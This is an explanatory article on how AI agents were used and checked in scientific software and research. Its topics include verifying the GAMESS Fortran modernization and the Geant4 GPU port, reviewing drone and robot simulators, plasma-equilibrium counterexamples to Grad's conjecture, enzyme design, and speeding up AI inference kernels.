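
iMagazine reports that Argon's changes went to xTB's GitHub repository, but it doesn't make clear whether the maintainers merged them. Google doesn't maintain xTB, so if Grimme's group accepted the changes, people outside the company with a strong interest in correct results have checked them.

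### How programmers check that the results are the same

When a program has no tests, programmers can check a new version by running it and the old one on identical inputs and comparing the outputs, a method called differential testing. Mistral's engineers built software for this comparison before they translated the reservoir simulator.

Two correct programs can give different numbers, so requiring identical outputs can reject a correct program. Computers store most scientific values in double precision, which uses 64 bits per number and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. This format can store every whole number up to 2^53, or about 9.007 × 10^15, but only even numbers between 2^53 and 2^54.

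The number 10^16 is in that range. Take the sum of 10^16, −10^16 and 1, and group it in two ways:

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

In the second line, the exact value of −10^16 + 1 is −9,999,999,999,999,999. This is an odd number, so the computer has to round it to one of its two even neighbors. Both are equally close, and the standard rule for ties selects −10^16, so the 1 is lost before the last addition. The grouping wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, but here it changes the answer from 1 to 0.

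Modernization often changes how arithmetic is grouped. A GPU may divide a sum of a million numbers among thousands of small calculations and then add up the partial results. A compiler may also rearrange arithmetic to make it faster. The results usually start to differ around the sixteenth digit, but a program that repeats a calculation many times can amplify the difference. In a weather simulation, it can change which storms appear two weeks later. It can also push a value across a threshold, so that the program takes another branch. In a structure prediction, for example, one version might stop after 40 steps and the other after 41.

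Programmers therefore often accept a new result if it is close enough to the old one:

|new − old| ≤ ε × |old|

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest relative difference the test allows, and it has to suit the program's purpose. For example, the total energy of a water molecule is about −76.4 hartrees (the hartree is the unit of energy in quantum chemistry). With ε = 0.0001, the test would accept an error of 0.0076 hartrees. Chemists often want energy differences to within about 0.0016 hartrees, so this test would pass results that are useless to them. If the tolerance is too strict, the test rejects correct programs, and people may start to ignore its warnings.

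Turner describes a code modernization tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that requires users to declare tolerances. The tool also plants errors in the code to check whether the tests fail. A test that still passes when a plus is changed to a minus would probably miss a real mistake in the same place.

Some programs use random numbers, so even two runs of the same version differ. Programmers can give the old and new versions the same sequence of random numbers, or compare averages and distributions over many runs. They can also check laws that every correct result must satisfy, such as the conservation of energy.

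### GAMESS: from Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008

Shen and colleagues at Old Dominion University and Iowa State University, some of whom develop GAMESS, avoided tolerances by forbidding any change to the arithmetic. Their agents converted 12 GAMESS files, containing 56,448 lines and 225 subroutines, from Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008. The files compute the repulsion between electrons, and nearly every calculation in GAMESS depends on them, so an error could change published results without anyone noticing.

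The researchers used Claude Code with four successive Claude models. In each session, an agent either converted a file, tested it or reviewed its style. The agents also wrote and revised the conversion rules. People wrote no code, but they approved commands that could have side effects and decided whether results were acceptable. Two people had to approve each merge.

For each file, an agent read the original and wrote a new version, a log of the changes, and a small test program. The test program ran the old and new routines on the same artificial inputs, about 255,000 across the project. The agent then built a complete copy of GAMESS in which only that file was new and ran 51 calculations, 49 of them standard tests that come with GAMESS. GAMESS users treat the published energies as reference values down to the last digit. A single different digit in the relevant output counted as a failure,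 even in the twelfth decimal place. As a second check, the agent ran the developers' own regression tests, which allow small differences.

All 12 files passed. The researchers ran 51 calculations with each file, 612 in total, and found no difference that mattered to the chemistry. They compared only the numbers GAMESS prints, so they could have missed a difference beyond the last printed digit. The final round of tests took about seven and a half hours, or 37 minutes per file.

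Most of the edited lines needed only mechanical changes, such as replacing .EQ. with ==. Commercial tools have made such changes for decades, and the study didn't compare the agents with them. The agents' advantage was in decisions that depend on what the code means. For example, Fortran 77 lets programmers use variables without declaring them, so an agent had to infer each variable's type from how it was used. The agents also left 718 GO TO statements in place and labeled them, because removing them risked changing how the program selects its calculations.

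Neither the agents nor the compiler caught one serious error. To save memory, GAMESS uses the same 64-bit slots to store either one decimal number or four packed whole numbers. The original code declared the slots as decimal numbers, and an agent copied the declaration, which scrambled the packed numbers in the new version. The small test program did not expose the error even after 10,000 trials, because the faulty code runs only when a memory buffer fills up. The first standard test did expose it, giving an initial energy of −61.29 hartrees, compared with −37.17 from the original code.

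An agent then found the cause by writing a script that put old subroutines back into the new file, narrowing 38 candidates to one in five rounds. It corrected the declaration and added a rule to the shared instructions so that later conversions would check for the same pattern. The correction came to six lines out of 55,916. A reviewer would be very unlikely to notice the error by reading, particularly since the declaration matched the original.

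Another mistake shows a weakness of differential testing. For three files, the agents had built the small test programs without a compiler setting that the rest of GAMESS uses. The old and new routines both ran without it, so their outputs agreed and the tests passed. The problem was discovered only when the project standardized its settings. Comparing two versions can't reveal an error that affects both equally, so a team also needs independent reference values. GAMESS had published energies to check against, but many programs have no such values.

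### Geant4: moving two functions to a GPU

*Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) addresses the kind of modernization where exact equality is hardest to keep. It deals with Geant4, a C++ program that simulates how particles travel through matter and is used in detector design and medical imaging. Like old Fortran programs, Geant4 contains decades of code that was written for ordinary processors and would run faster on GPUs.

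The researchers chose two functions, one that calculates what happens when a photon scatters off an electron (Compton scattering) and one that assigns energy and motion to the fragments of an atomic nucleus (Fermi breakup). Experts had already written a GPU version of the Compton function for the Celeritas project. The researchers knew of no GPU version of the Fermi function, so a solution was less likely to be in the model's training data.

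Their system searches for better code the same way AlphaEvolve does. When a variant fails, the system can record which choices conflicted, and the evidence for the conflict, in a certificate. A separate program checks the certificate and then blocks that combination of choices in later variants.

The tests compared outputs within fixed tolerances and required exact matches where possible, such as in the number of random numbers a function used. Other tests checked conservation laws and looked for memory errors on the GPU. The researchers also used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the GPU processes each input exactly once. They kept some test inputs out of the search so that the model couldn't tune its code to them.

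On about 250,000 inputs, the GPU version of the Compton function took 2.189 milliseconds, while the original took 30.162 on a CPU, a speedup of 13.78 times. The GPU version of the Fermi function took 14.447 milliseconds, down from 340.090, a speedup of 23.54 times. The GPU times include converting the data and moving it to and from the GPU. The comparison slightly favors the GPU versions because only the originals had to reserve memory during the timed run. The calls to the language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost less than $10 in total.

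The expert-written Celeritas code is a tougher baseline. In GPU calculations alone, the generated Compton code processed 14.9% more inputs per second than Celeritas. With data transfers included, it took only about 3% less time, because transfers made up most of the total. Combining parts of both versions raised the gain over Celeritas to 16.1%.

Some of the gains came from small reductions in computation. The generated Compton code reuses a value that Celeritas recalculates. In the Fermi function, the model replaced some exponentiations with multiplication, but kept the original formula where rounding could push a value across a threshold.

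A separate test with a cheaper model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, measured the effect of the certificates. The model proposed settings for running the code:

| | Without certificates | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed the correctness tests | 55% | 90% |
| Proposals that passed and raised throughput by over 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Proposals that passed and raised throughput by over 20% | 30% | 35% |
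| Best gain in throughput on inputs kept out of the search | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Cost of model calls | $0.0535 | $0.0782 |

The certificates greatly reduced the number of failures but barely improved the best result. They are therefore most useful when a failed attempt wastes a lot of time, as it would if each test took hours. The evidence is thin, though. All the percentages of proposals are multiples of five, so each group may have had as few as 20 proposals, with 11 passing in one and 18 in the other.

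The researchers measured two functions and left the full simulation to later work. By Amdahl's law, the whole simulation would speed up by less than the two functions did. A full GPU version would also need its functions to work together, which can't be confirmed by testing them individually.

### What people still had to do

Both studies support delegating much of the work when a machine can check the result. Nobody read the 55,916 lines that the GAMESS agents produced, and reading them would have been a poor use of time, since the standard tests found the worst error immediately. People were more useful in questioning the tests. A person noticed the wrong compiler setting, and the researchers found three faults in the testing software, including one that made it report good runs as failures.

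In the ADK run, by contrast, reviewers had to judge whether each gain justified more complicated code, which tests can't measure. The Chromium refactoring probably needed both tests and human judgment. Tests can show that pages still load, but engineers have to decide where one part of the browser should end and another begin.

Programs without good reference results need more preparation. Mistral's engineers had agents document the reservoir simulator before the translation, and people supervised the work throughout. The programmer with the 1982 code had no such setup and reports succeeding only on about the fifth attempt, after frequent corrections. Claude followed the many dependencies well but made mistakes with the rules for COMMON blocks and needed close guidance on the design.

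Even the GAMESS conversion isn't finished. Its developers are still running a larger set of tests and haven't yet put the new files into the version that chemists use. The new files also still contain all 1,066 of their original COMMON statements. Other files share these COMMON blocks, so the developers can't replace the blocks one file at a time or test a single new file with the rest of the code unchanged. Replacing them would be harder, and more like Argon's work in Chromium, which spanned hundreds of files.

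## Reviewing Wing's drone simulator and building robot simulations

In one of Google's launch examples, Argon reviewed the flight simulator of Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, and proposed fixes to its modeling. The GAMESS researchers could treat the old program's output as the right answer, but a simulator of a physical machine can produce the same numbers for years and still be wrong about the machine. It is unclear which parts of the simulator Argon faulted and whether Wing adopted the fixes.

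Drone developers use simulators because real test flights need a suitable place, depend on the weather and can end in a crash, according to *Simulating UAVs In Unreal Engine* (Skyforest, 2026). Wing's drones fly beyond the operator's sight. They automatically check the delivery area for obstacles and can move before lowering an order, according to *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones* (Ryan, 2026). In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a gust near a tree, thousands of times with small variations. But if the simulator underestimates the force of the wind, the simulated drone may pass a test that the real one would fail.

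### What a flight simulator computes

A flight simulator divides a flight into short time steps, often a hundredth of a second or less. At each step it stores the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. *Drone physics* (Ahmed, 2024) models a drone as free to move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so each of these four quantities takes three numbers.

The simulator first adds up the forces. Rotors produce thrust, wings produce lift, drag slows the drone and gravity pulls it down. Wind changes how fast and from which direction the air meets the drone, and therefore affects all of these except gravity. The total force F then gives the new velocity and position:

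new velocity = old velocity + (F/m) × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

Here m is the drone's mass and Δt is the length of the step. Suppose a 6-kilogram drone flies level at 30 meters per second (m/s), with 12 newtons of thrust and 9 newtons of drag. The remaining 3 newtons accelerate it by 0.5 m/s per second. After a hundredth of a second, it flies at 30.005 m/s and has moved about 30 centimeters. The simulator calculates rotation similarly, from the forces that twist the drone.

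Next, the simulator calculates what the drone's sensors would report, including their usual errors. The control software reads these values and sets the motor speeds for the next step. This can be the same software that flies the real drone. *Light-Physics Drone Simulation*, a specification from DroneUp, another drone company, requires every simulated drone to include the onboard software as well as the physics.

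The control software can hide mistakes in the physics. If the simulated drag is too low, the software holds the drone at 30 m/s with less power, and the flight path looks normal. The mistake affects only the battery, which seems to last longer than it would in a real flight.

### Coding errors and modeling errors

A simulator has a coding error if the program doesn't compute the equation its developers intended, and a modeling error if it computes that equation but the equation doesn't match the aircraft.

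A careful reader can find many coding errors without flying anything, and Ahmed's article contains an error of this kind. He gives a formula for the drone's rotation about its own axes, which is what its gyroscopes measure, and then writes the result out term by term. The formula adjusts the pitch rate (how fast the nose rises or falls) for the roll angle (how far the drone leans to one side), but the written-out version omits this adjustment. The two versions agree in level flight. At a roll of 30 degrees, the written-out version overstates the rotation that pitching causes about the drone's side-to-side axis by about 15% and misses a rotation about its vertical axis equal to half the pitch rate.

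If a programmer copied the written-out version into a simulator, tests in level flight wouldn't reveal the mistake. A person or a language model could find it by multiplying out the formula. A reviewer can also run simple cases with known answers. For example, a drone that falls from rest without drag should drop 4.9 meters in the first second.

Some modeling errors are also visible in the code. The following illustration is invented and isn't Wing's case. The drag from air pushing against a drone's body is roughly

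D = ½ρCAv²

where ρ is the density of the air, A is a reference area, C is a coefficient that depends on the drone's shape, and v is airspeed, the drone's speed relative to the air. (Wings cause additional drag when they produce lift, which this example ignores.) Suppose the simulator uses ground speed instead. On a calm day, the two speeds are equal and the result is correct. If the drone covers the ground at 30 m/s into an 8 m/s headwind, its airspeed is 38 m/s, and the simulator omits a factor of (38/30)², or about 1.6. The drag on the drone described earlier is then 14.4 newtons, more than its 12 newtons of thrust. The simulated drone speeds up when the real one would slow down.

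This would be a coding error if the developers had meant to use airspeed and a programmer chose the wrong variable, and a modeling error if they had specified ground speed. A reviewer who knows basic aerodynamics could find it either way. Language models have learned from many physics textbooks, so Argon could plausibly find equations in Wing's simulator that contradict known physics or leave out an important effect.

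A reviewer can point out that the value of C looks unusual, but can't determine the right value by reading the code. If the code contains 0.03 and the real drone's coefficient is 0.04, nothing in the program looks wrong. Engineers need measurements from a wind tunnel or from flights in which they record airspeed and power. The same applies to the strength of gusts between houses, the errors of a particular sensor and the capacity of an old battery.

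Fitting a simulator to flight data can also hide an error in its equations. Suppose engineers set C so that the simulator with the ground-speed error predicts the right battery use for round trips in an 8 m/s wind. The power needed to overcome drag is drag times airspeed, so it grows with the cube of airspeed. At a ground speed of 30 m/s, the real drone needs about 2.03 times as much of this power flying into the wind as it would on a calm day, and 0.39 times as much flying with the wind, for an average of 1.21. The engineers would therefore set C about 21% too high to make up for the missing wind.

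If Argon then corrected the speed but left C alone, the simulator would overestimate this power by 21% in every flight. So a correct fix can make a simulator's predictions worse until engineers measure its coefficients again. Wing therefore couldn't judge Argon's proposals from the code alone, but it could compare the simulator's predictions before and after each fix with recorded flights that engineers hadn't used to set the coefficients.

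### The cornhole test

Google did test another of Argon's simulations on a real robot. Argon used a video of a person playing cornhole, a game in which players throw small bags at a sloping board with a hole in it, to write a simulation of the game. It then used the simulation to train Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, to play. The robot sank seven shots in a row.

何 (2026), in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*, describes four steps:

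1. Argon tracked the person's arm in the video and translated the movement to the robot's joints and hand.
2. It measured the board's position with the cameras in the robot's head and built a simulation of the robot and the board.
3. It practiced in the simulation, changing the robot's posture and swing until the arm moved in a smooth arc.
4. It watched where the real robot's throws landed and moved the release point by a few centimeters.

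The last step was probably necessary because small errors matter in throwing. If a bag lands at the height it was released from, the distance grows with the square of the release speed. A 1% error in speed changes an eight-meter throw by about 16 centimeters, and the hole in a standard board is about 15 centimeters wide. A simulation would have to model the robot's motors and its grip on the bag very closely to get the throw right the first time. With real throws, Argon could correct the combined error without knowing each cause.

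The seven shots show that the whole procedure worked, but they are weak evidence for how accurate the simulation was. *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку* (Antipov, 2026) notes that Google didn't publish the number of throws before the successful run. If Google had decided in advance to count exactly seven throws, even a robot that succeeds 65% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of sinking them all. But a robot that succeeds half the time has nearly a one-in-three chance of making seven in a row at some point in 100 throws. It would help to know how the first real throws landed, before Argon moved the release point. Antipov adds that Google hasn't shown how well the skill works when conditions change, such as when someone moves the board.

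According to 何, the method takes hours, while building such a simulation by hand takes weeks. The saving is plausible, since Argon can write the code for a board and a robot very quickly. However, Google published no measurements comparing the method's cost or speed with traditional methods, and the robot's existing software and Argon's training also contributed to the result.

### A trash bin, a desk and a video model

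*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Google's post on robotics, describes a task in which Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, had to throw soda cans into a bin whose lid opens with a foot pedal. Argon built a copy of the bin with moving parts in MuJoCo, a physics engine (software that calculates how objects move and collide). In the simulation, Spot could practice balancing on three legs while pressing the pedal with the fourth, without the risk that a fall could break an expensive robot.

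Besides using the simulation, Google's engineers told Argon to check through the front cameras that Spot's foot was above the pedal before it stepped down. They also asked for two more agents, one to check the foot and another to check that the hand was over the open bin. A rough simulation is more useful for the bin than for cornhole because Spot could pause and correct its position, whereas a cornhole player can't change a throw after letting go of the bag. Rao doesn't give a success rate for the task, so it is hard to say how reliable Spot became.

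The instructions also referred to an existing set of skills for moving Spot and handling objects. Argon had to learn the new combination of balancing, pressing and dropping, but it didn't have to work out how to walk.

The best measurements come from a test with robot arms at a desk. Argon built a three-dimensional simulation from a single photo of the desk. Antipov reports that it then created 77 tasks and more than 4,500 practice episodes. After Google used the resulting data, the real robot's success rate rose from 56% to 75%, and its average time per task fell from 35 seconds to 24.

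This is better evidence than the cornhole run because it includes a baseline and counts failures, but its strength depends on the number of attempts. Nine successes in 16 attempts followed by 12 in 16 would give the same percentages, and luck could easily explain that difference. Luck would be very unlikely to explain the same improvement with 200 attempts before and 200 after. The comparison also doesn't show whether a simulation built by hand would have helped as much.

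A photo can show where a cup stands, but not how heavy or slippery it is. Argon has to estimate these properties from what it has learned about similar objects, and any wrong estimate becomes a modeling error. Rao writes that Argon can also build simulations from hand-drawn sketches, which contain even less information. Developers often handle this uncertainty by varying weight and friction between practice episodes, so the robot learns movements that work for a range of values.

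More computing power doesn't correct a simulator's errors. Google Cloud's *Build safe, adaptive physical agents* advertises a version of MuJoCo that runs up to 100 times as fast as the standard one. A robot can practice far more with it, but if the simulated floor has too much friction, every practice run has the same fault. Semafor's *Apptronik turns robot simulations into reality* gives aging hardware and a slipping foot as examples of what simulations miss. Apptronik therefore also tests its robots at a site called Robot Park and will share the data with Google DeepMind, a research partner and investor.

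In another of Rao's examples, Argon used Gemini Omni, a video world model, as a simulator. Omni learned from recordings to generate video of what happens next, and it contains no hand-written physics. Argon directed a pair of simulated robot hands to spell "ARGON" with five Scrabble tiles. This took 33 steps, and after each one Argon looked at the generated frames and wrote the next instruction.

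Google's engineers told Argon to name the places that become empty when an object moves. A video model may generate a Scrabble tile in its new place and leave a copy in the old one. A physics engine avoids this error because it stores one position for each tile. A reviewer could find the cause of a fault in a conventional drone simulator by reading its equations, but an engineer can't do this with a video model because its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers. The only way to check the model's predictions is to compare them with what real objects do, but the Scrabble example took place entirely in generated video.

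## Research results in plasma physics and enzyme design

Argon's best-documented contribution to science is a set of formulas that describe plasma in a magnetic field. Anyone can check on paper whether each formula solves its equation. Google's scientists also used the model to design enzymes, which they had to test in a laboratory.

### Stellarators and Grad's conjecture

Fusion experiments heat hydrogen to around 100 million degrees, at which point it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. A magnetic field can keep the plasma away from the walls, because charged particles spiral along field lines and don't easily cross them. Most devices bend the field into a ring so the field lines have no open ends. In a tokamak, the ring is round and a strong current through the plasma twists the field lines. A stellarator twists them mainly through the shape of its magnets,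 so its plasma forms a lumpy, twisted ring.

The plasma is in equilibrium when the magnetic force balances its pressure everywhere:

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p and ∇ · B = 0

Here B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. In suitable units, ∇ × B is the electric current, so the left side of the first equation is the force the field exerts on the plasma. The right side is the change in pressure from place to place. The second equation means that field lines never begin or end.

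The pressure is therefore the same all along a field line. Ideally, the lines wrap around nested surfaces of equal pressure, like the layers of an onion bent into a ring. The innermost layer shrinks to a closed curve called the magnetic axis. Heat then has to cross every layer to escape. But López (2026) points out in *Exact nonsymmetric vacuum magnetic field with nested toroidal flux surfaces* that nested surfaces aren't guaranteed without symmetry. Some field lines may instead form separate islands or wander chaotically.

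In 1967, the plasma physicist Harold Grad conjectured that smooth equilibria of this kind exist only in symmetric shapes. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) uses a precise modern version. Under this version, any smooth equilibrium with nested pressure surfaces and a field that is zero nowhere, except perhaps on the magnetic axis, must have at least one of three symmetries: it looks the same in a mirror, after a turn by any angle about an axis, or after a screw-like movement.

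The conjecture makes an exception for isolated equilibria. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026) defines an equilibrium as isolated if every nearby equilibrium is a trivial rescaling or translation of it. A counterexample must therefore belong to a family of equilibria whose shape changes gradually.

Grad's doubts came from field lines that close on themselves. A point moving at a speed equal to the field strength must take the same time to complete every closed line on a given surface, or the equations require an infinite current. These times are equal in a round ring, where the closed lines on a surface are rotated copies of one another, but there is no obvious reason for them to be equal in a lumpy ring. If the twist varies between surfaces, infinitely many surfaces have closed lines, and the condition must hold on all of them.

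### The first counterexamples

*On the existence of fibered three-dimensional perfect fluid equilibria* (Drivas, Elgindi and Ginsberg, October 2025) reviewed the few solutions then known without a continuous symmetry. Dietrich Lortz had proved in 1970 that solutions exist for some lumpy rings, but his rings were mirror-symmetric, which the conjecture allows. Their field lines also had no overall twist, which makes them unsuitable for confining a plasma.

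Gómez-Serrano and colleagues refuted the conjecture in September 2026. They planned the proof themselves and used OpenAI and Anthropic models to fill in technical details, then had the result checked by computer in Lean. But their equilibria have no explicit formula, and the field lines run only the short way around the ring.

In the same month, Matt Landreman of the University of Maryland published the first explicit formulas, in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026). He found them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed every equation by hand.

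Landreman's simpler family comes from stretching a round solution from the 1960s. Consider again the point that moves along a field line with a velocity equal to the field. In the round solution, its acceleration is

(−x, −y, −4z)

where x and y are its horizontal coordinates and z is its height. Each coordinate behaves like a weight on a spring, and z oscillates twice as fast as the others. Now multiply every x by one constant and every y by another. Each acceleration grows by the same factor as its coordinate, so the spring equations still hold, although the ring no longer looks the same all the way around. The pressure that balances the magnetic force is then

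p = constant − (x² + y² + 4z²)/2 − |B|²/2

The springs also solve the problem of closed lines. A spring of this kind takes the same time for a small swing as for a large one, so the point takes the same time to return to its start on every line.

The amount of stretching, ε, can take any value between 0 and 1, so these equilibria aren't isolated. At ε = 0.5, the two constants are about 1.22 and 0.71. The pressure surfaces also shift within the stretched field, so the ring doesn't simply become an oval. Seen from above, the magnetic axis is still a circle, but it rises and falls twice on its way around, like the edge of a saddle. Landreman's other family is more complicated, and the twist of its field lines varies from surface to surface.

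### What Argon's agents added

Both of Landreman's families have stellarator symmetry, meaning that a half-turn about a certain horizontal line leaves the surfaces the same and changes only the direction of the field. This is not one of the three symmetries in Grad's conjecture, so the formulas are valid counterexamples. Landreman listed finding formulas without stellarator symmetry as an open problem because they would be useful for testing software.

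Three Google DeepMind researchers and Landreman solved this problem with Gemini 4 agents in Antigravity. *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026) is dated 7 October, six days before Argon's general release. The paper evidently contains the result that *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* describes as a broader class of counterexamples. The class is broader because each new family includes one of Landreman's as a special case.

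For the simpler family, the solution was to add a term to the round field before stretching it. The term changes sign between the upper and lower halves of the ring, and a number τ₀ between −1 and 1 sets its size. Adding the term weakens the springs and moves the center of the vertical oscillation. Each coordinate's acceleration still depends only on that coordinate, so the stretching works as before. The point still completes every line in the same time, which is now 2π/√(1 − τ₀²). Setting τ₀ to zero gives back Landreman's formula.

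The change to the other family is even shorter. Landreman had treated a constant in his derivation as real, and the new version lets it be complex. The imaginary part tilts the nested surfaces and breaks the symmetry without moving the magnetic axis.

The researchers gave the agents Landreman's paper and a list of the questions it left open. The agents proposed the generalized solutions, and promising candidates appeared within hours. Argon also drafted parts of the paper and wrote code to check the formulas. The researchers chose the problem, steered the agents and put the results through several rounds of review to find errors. They then independently rederived every formula and checked it with symbolic algebra software.

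This was a smaller step than finding the first formulas, because the agents had two working solutions to modify and a clear goal, and other models had already helped to refute the conjecture. Still, most changes to such a solution would destroy the balance of forces, and the agents found places where a new parameter preserves it. The "hours" cover only the time until candidates appeared, so it is unclear how long people spent on steering and checking.

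### Exact solutions as tests for simulation codes

Programs such as VMEC and DESC compute stellarator equilibria approximately. They represent the plasma's shape as a sum of waves and adjust the size of each wave until the forces nearly balance. A developer can test a program by checking how much force is left over or by comparing it with another program, but both programs may share a mistake. If there is a formula for the exact solution, the developer can give the program the outer surface and the pressure, then compare the field it computes inside with the correct one. The error should shrink as the program uses more waves.

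Stellarator symmetry halves the number of wave sizes that a program has to find. Landreman's formulas therefore can't be used to test the other half, where a wrong sign could go unnoticed. The October formulas cover that half too. For example, they give a volume-averaged ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure of 3.51% for one of Landreman's rings, with ε = 0.5, and 4.49% with τ₀ = 0.5 and the same setting for the outer surface. If a program settles on 4.6% in the second case, either the program has a fault or the user has set up the test incorrectly.

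The October solutions resemble real stellarators only loosely. They consist of two identical segments, while most stellarators have at least three and Germany's Wendelstein 7-X has five. A month later, a larger group from the same team removed this limit, again with Gemini 4 agents. *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for any number of segments. For some of these, it also gives the matching field just outside the plasma, which can be used to test programs that have to find the plasma's edge themselves.

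The researchers also proved that all their November equilibria are unstable. The forces balance, but a small disturbance can grow, as with a pencil standing on its point. The equilibria can still be used to test a program that only calculates force balance, but they are ruled out as reactor designs.

Other mathematicians have since gone further. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* presents a counterexample with no symmetry, not even the half-turn symmetry about the vertical axis that the October solutions have. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) extends the result to knotted rings.

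### Designing a serine esterase

Google's scientists also used Argon to design serine esterases. An esterase is an enzyme that uses water to split esters, such as fats and polyester, into an acid and an alcohol. A serine esterase does this with serine, one of the amino acids that make up proteins. The serine bonds to the acid part of the ester, releasing the alcohol. A water molecule then frees the acid, and the serine can react with another ester.

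This sequence makes serine esterases hard to design because the active site (the pocket where the reaction happens) has to suit every stage. If it fits the first stage well and a later one badly, the acid stays attached and the enzyme stops working. Earlier designed enzymes mostly stayed rigid and handled reactions with only one or two steps, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes*.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington showed in 2025 how to design serine hydrolases, the larger group to which these enzymes belong. Designers first work out where the serine and a few helping amino acids must sit around the ester. A generative program then produces protein shapes that hold them there, and another program selects the remaining amino acids that should make the chain fold into that shape. Other programs predict the folded structure and discard designs whose active site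 appears wrong.

The laboratory work starts with DNA that encodes the surviving designs. Bacteria use the DNA to make the proteins, which researchers mix with an ester that releases a fluorescent dye when it splits. If fluorescence increases faster than in a mixture without the enzyme, the design may be active.

Baker's group tested over 300 proteins, according to Renewable Carbon's *Generating new enzymes with complex active sites*. Baker Lab's *Computational design of serine hydrolases* reports that the structures the group measured differed from the computer models by less than one angstrom (a ten-billionth of a meter).

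Argon probably ran specialized programs of this kind, since a general language model isn't built to calculate protein shapes. It is unclear which programs it used, which decisions it made and how long the design took.

### What five active designs could mean

Laboratory tests found catalytic activity in five of Google's new designs. The number tested is unclear, and it matters a great deal. The newsletter Plenty of Room gives the share of active designs in each round of the Baker group's work, which rose as the filtering improved. For a different reaction, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Computational design of metalloproteases*, found activity in 36% of 135 designed enzymes that use zinc to cut proteins. At these rates, five active designs would require very different numbers of attempts:

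| Earlier work | Share of designs active | Designs needed for five active ones, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Serine hydrolases, round 1 | 1.6% | About 310 |
| Serine hydrolases, round 2 | 5.2% | About 96 |
| Serine hydrolases, round 3 | 18% | About 28 |
| Zinc enzymes that cut proteins | 36% | About 14 |

Five out of 14 would be an excellent result for a serine esterase, but five out of 310 would be no better than the Baker group's first round.

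An enzyme can also show activity without being a true catalyst, which repeats its reaction. In the Baker group's third round, only two designs completed the whole reaction and started again. An enzyme that gets stuck can still release dye once, because the dye leaves before the acid does. A billion such proteins would release at most a billion dye molecules and then stop. Google's word "catalytic" suggests that its designs completed the cycle, but only measurements over time would show whether they did.

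The speed of Google's enzymes is unclear too. The Baker group's best design had a catalytic efficiency of 220,000 per molar per second. At one micromole of ester per liter, each enzyme molecule would split about one ester molecule every five seconds. Acetylcholinesterase, a natural serine esterase, would split roughly 100 per second at that concentration. The comparison is rough because the two enzymes act on different esters. Many natural enzymes are also much slower than acetylcholinesterase.

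### Proofs and laboratory measurements

A correct derivation proves the plasma result for every allowed value of ε and τ₀, and anyone who knows the mathematics can repeat it. The number of wrong formulas the agents proposed along the way doesn't affect its validity. With enzymes, the failures are needed to judge the design method, because even a poor method produces a few active proteins if the laboratory tests enough of them.

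A laboratory measurement applies to the samples and conditions tested, and something other than the designed enzyme may cause the signal. For example, the bacteria that make the proteins also make their own esterases, and traces left in the sample could split the test ester. Researchers usually check for this by replacing the crucial serine with another amino acid. If the activity disappears, the designed site was probably responsible. They can also determine the protein's structure to see whether it folded as planned. It is unclear whether Google did either.

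Neither kind of check measures how much Argon contributed. The October paper does describe how the researchers and agents divided the work, but a better test would be to give the same open questions to another model, or to a specialist working without one. For the enzymes, Google would need to run the same protein programs without Argon and test an equal number of the resulting designs in the same laboratory.

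## Faster AI software and the pace of AI research

Google also used Argon to speed up the software that runs AI models. Argon made the small language model Gemma 4 E2B run 2.85 times as fast on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. It turned an internal version of AlphaQubit, which corrects errors in quantum computers, into a single kernel with nearly double the throughput. Kernels run on accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. AI companies use similar software to develop their next models, so a model that improves this software might speed up AI research.

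### Why memory limits speed

An accelerator has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its arithmetic units. A kernel copies numbers from main memory, calculates with them and writes the results back. The arithmetic units often finish before the next numbers arrive, so programmers can speed up a kernel most by moving less data.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the active weights, the learned numbers that the model uses for that token. With a single user, this sets a limit:

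tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active weights

*Gemma 4 Day-1 Inference on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a post on the chipmaker Nvidia's developer forum, compares this limit with measurements. The computer reads 273 gigabytes per second, and the model has 31 billion weights:

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Limit (tokens per second) | Measured (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
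| 16 | 62 GB | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 31 GB | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 17.0 | 10.6 |

Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the model faster, but the rounding can make its answers worse. The chip also has to convert the compressed weights before using them, so the measured speed falls further below the limit.

Programmers can also fuse several operations into one kernel. Suppose a model multiplies a long list of numbers by a constant, adds another constant and replaces negative results with zero. Three separate kernels would each read the list and write it back, making six passes through main memory. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result, for a total of two passes. The chip also starts one kernel instead of three. Starting a kernel typically takes a few microseconds, which matters when the calculation itself takes only about as long.

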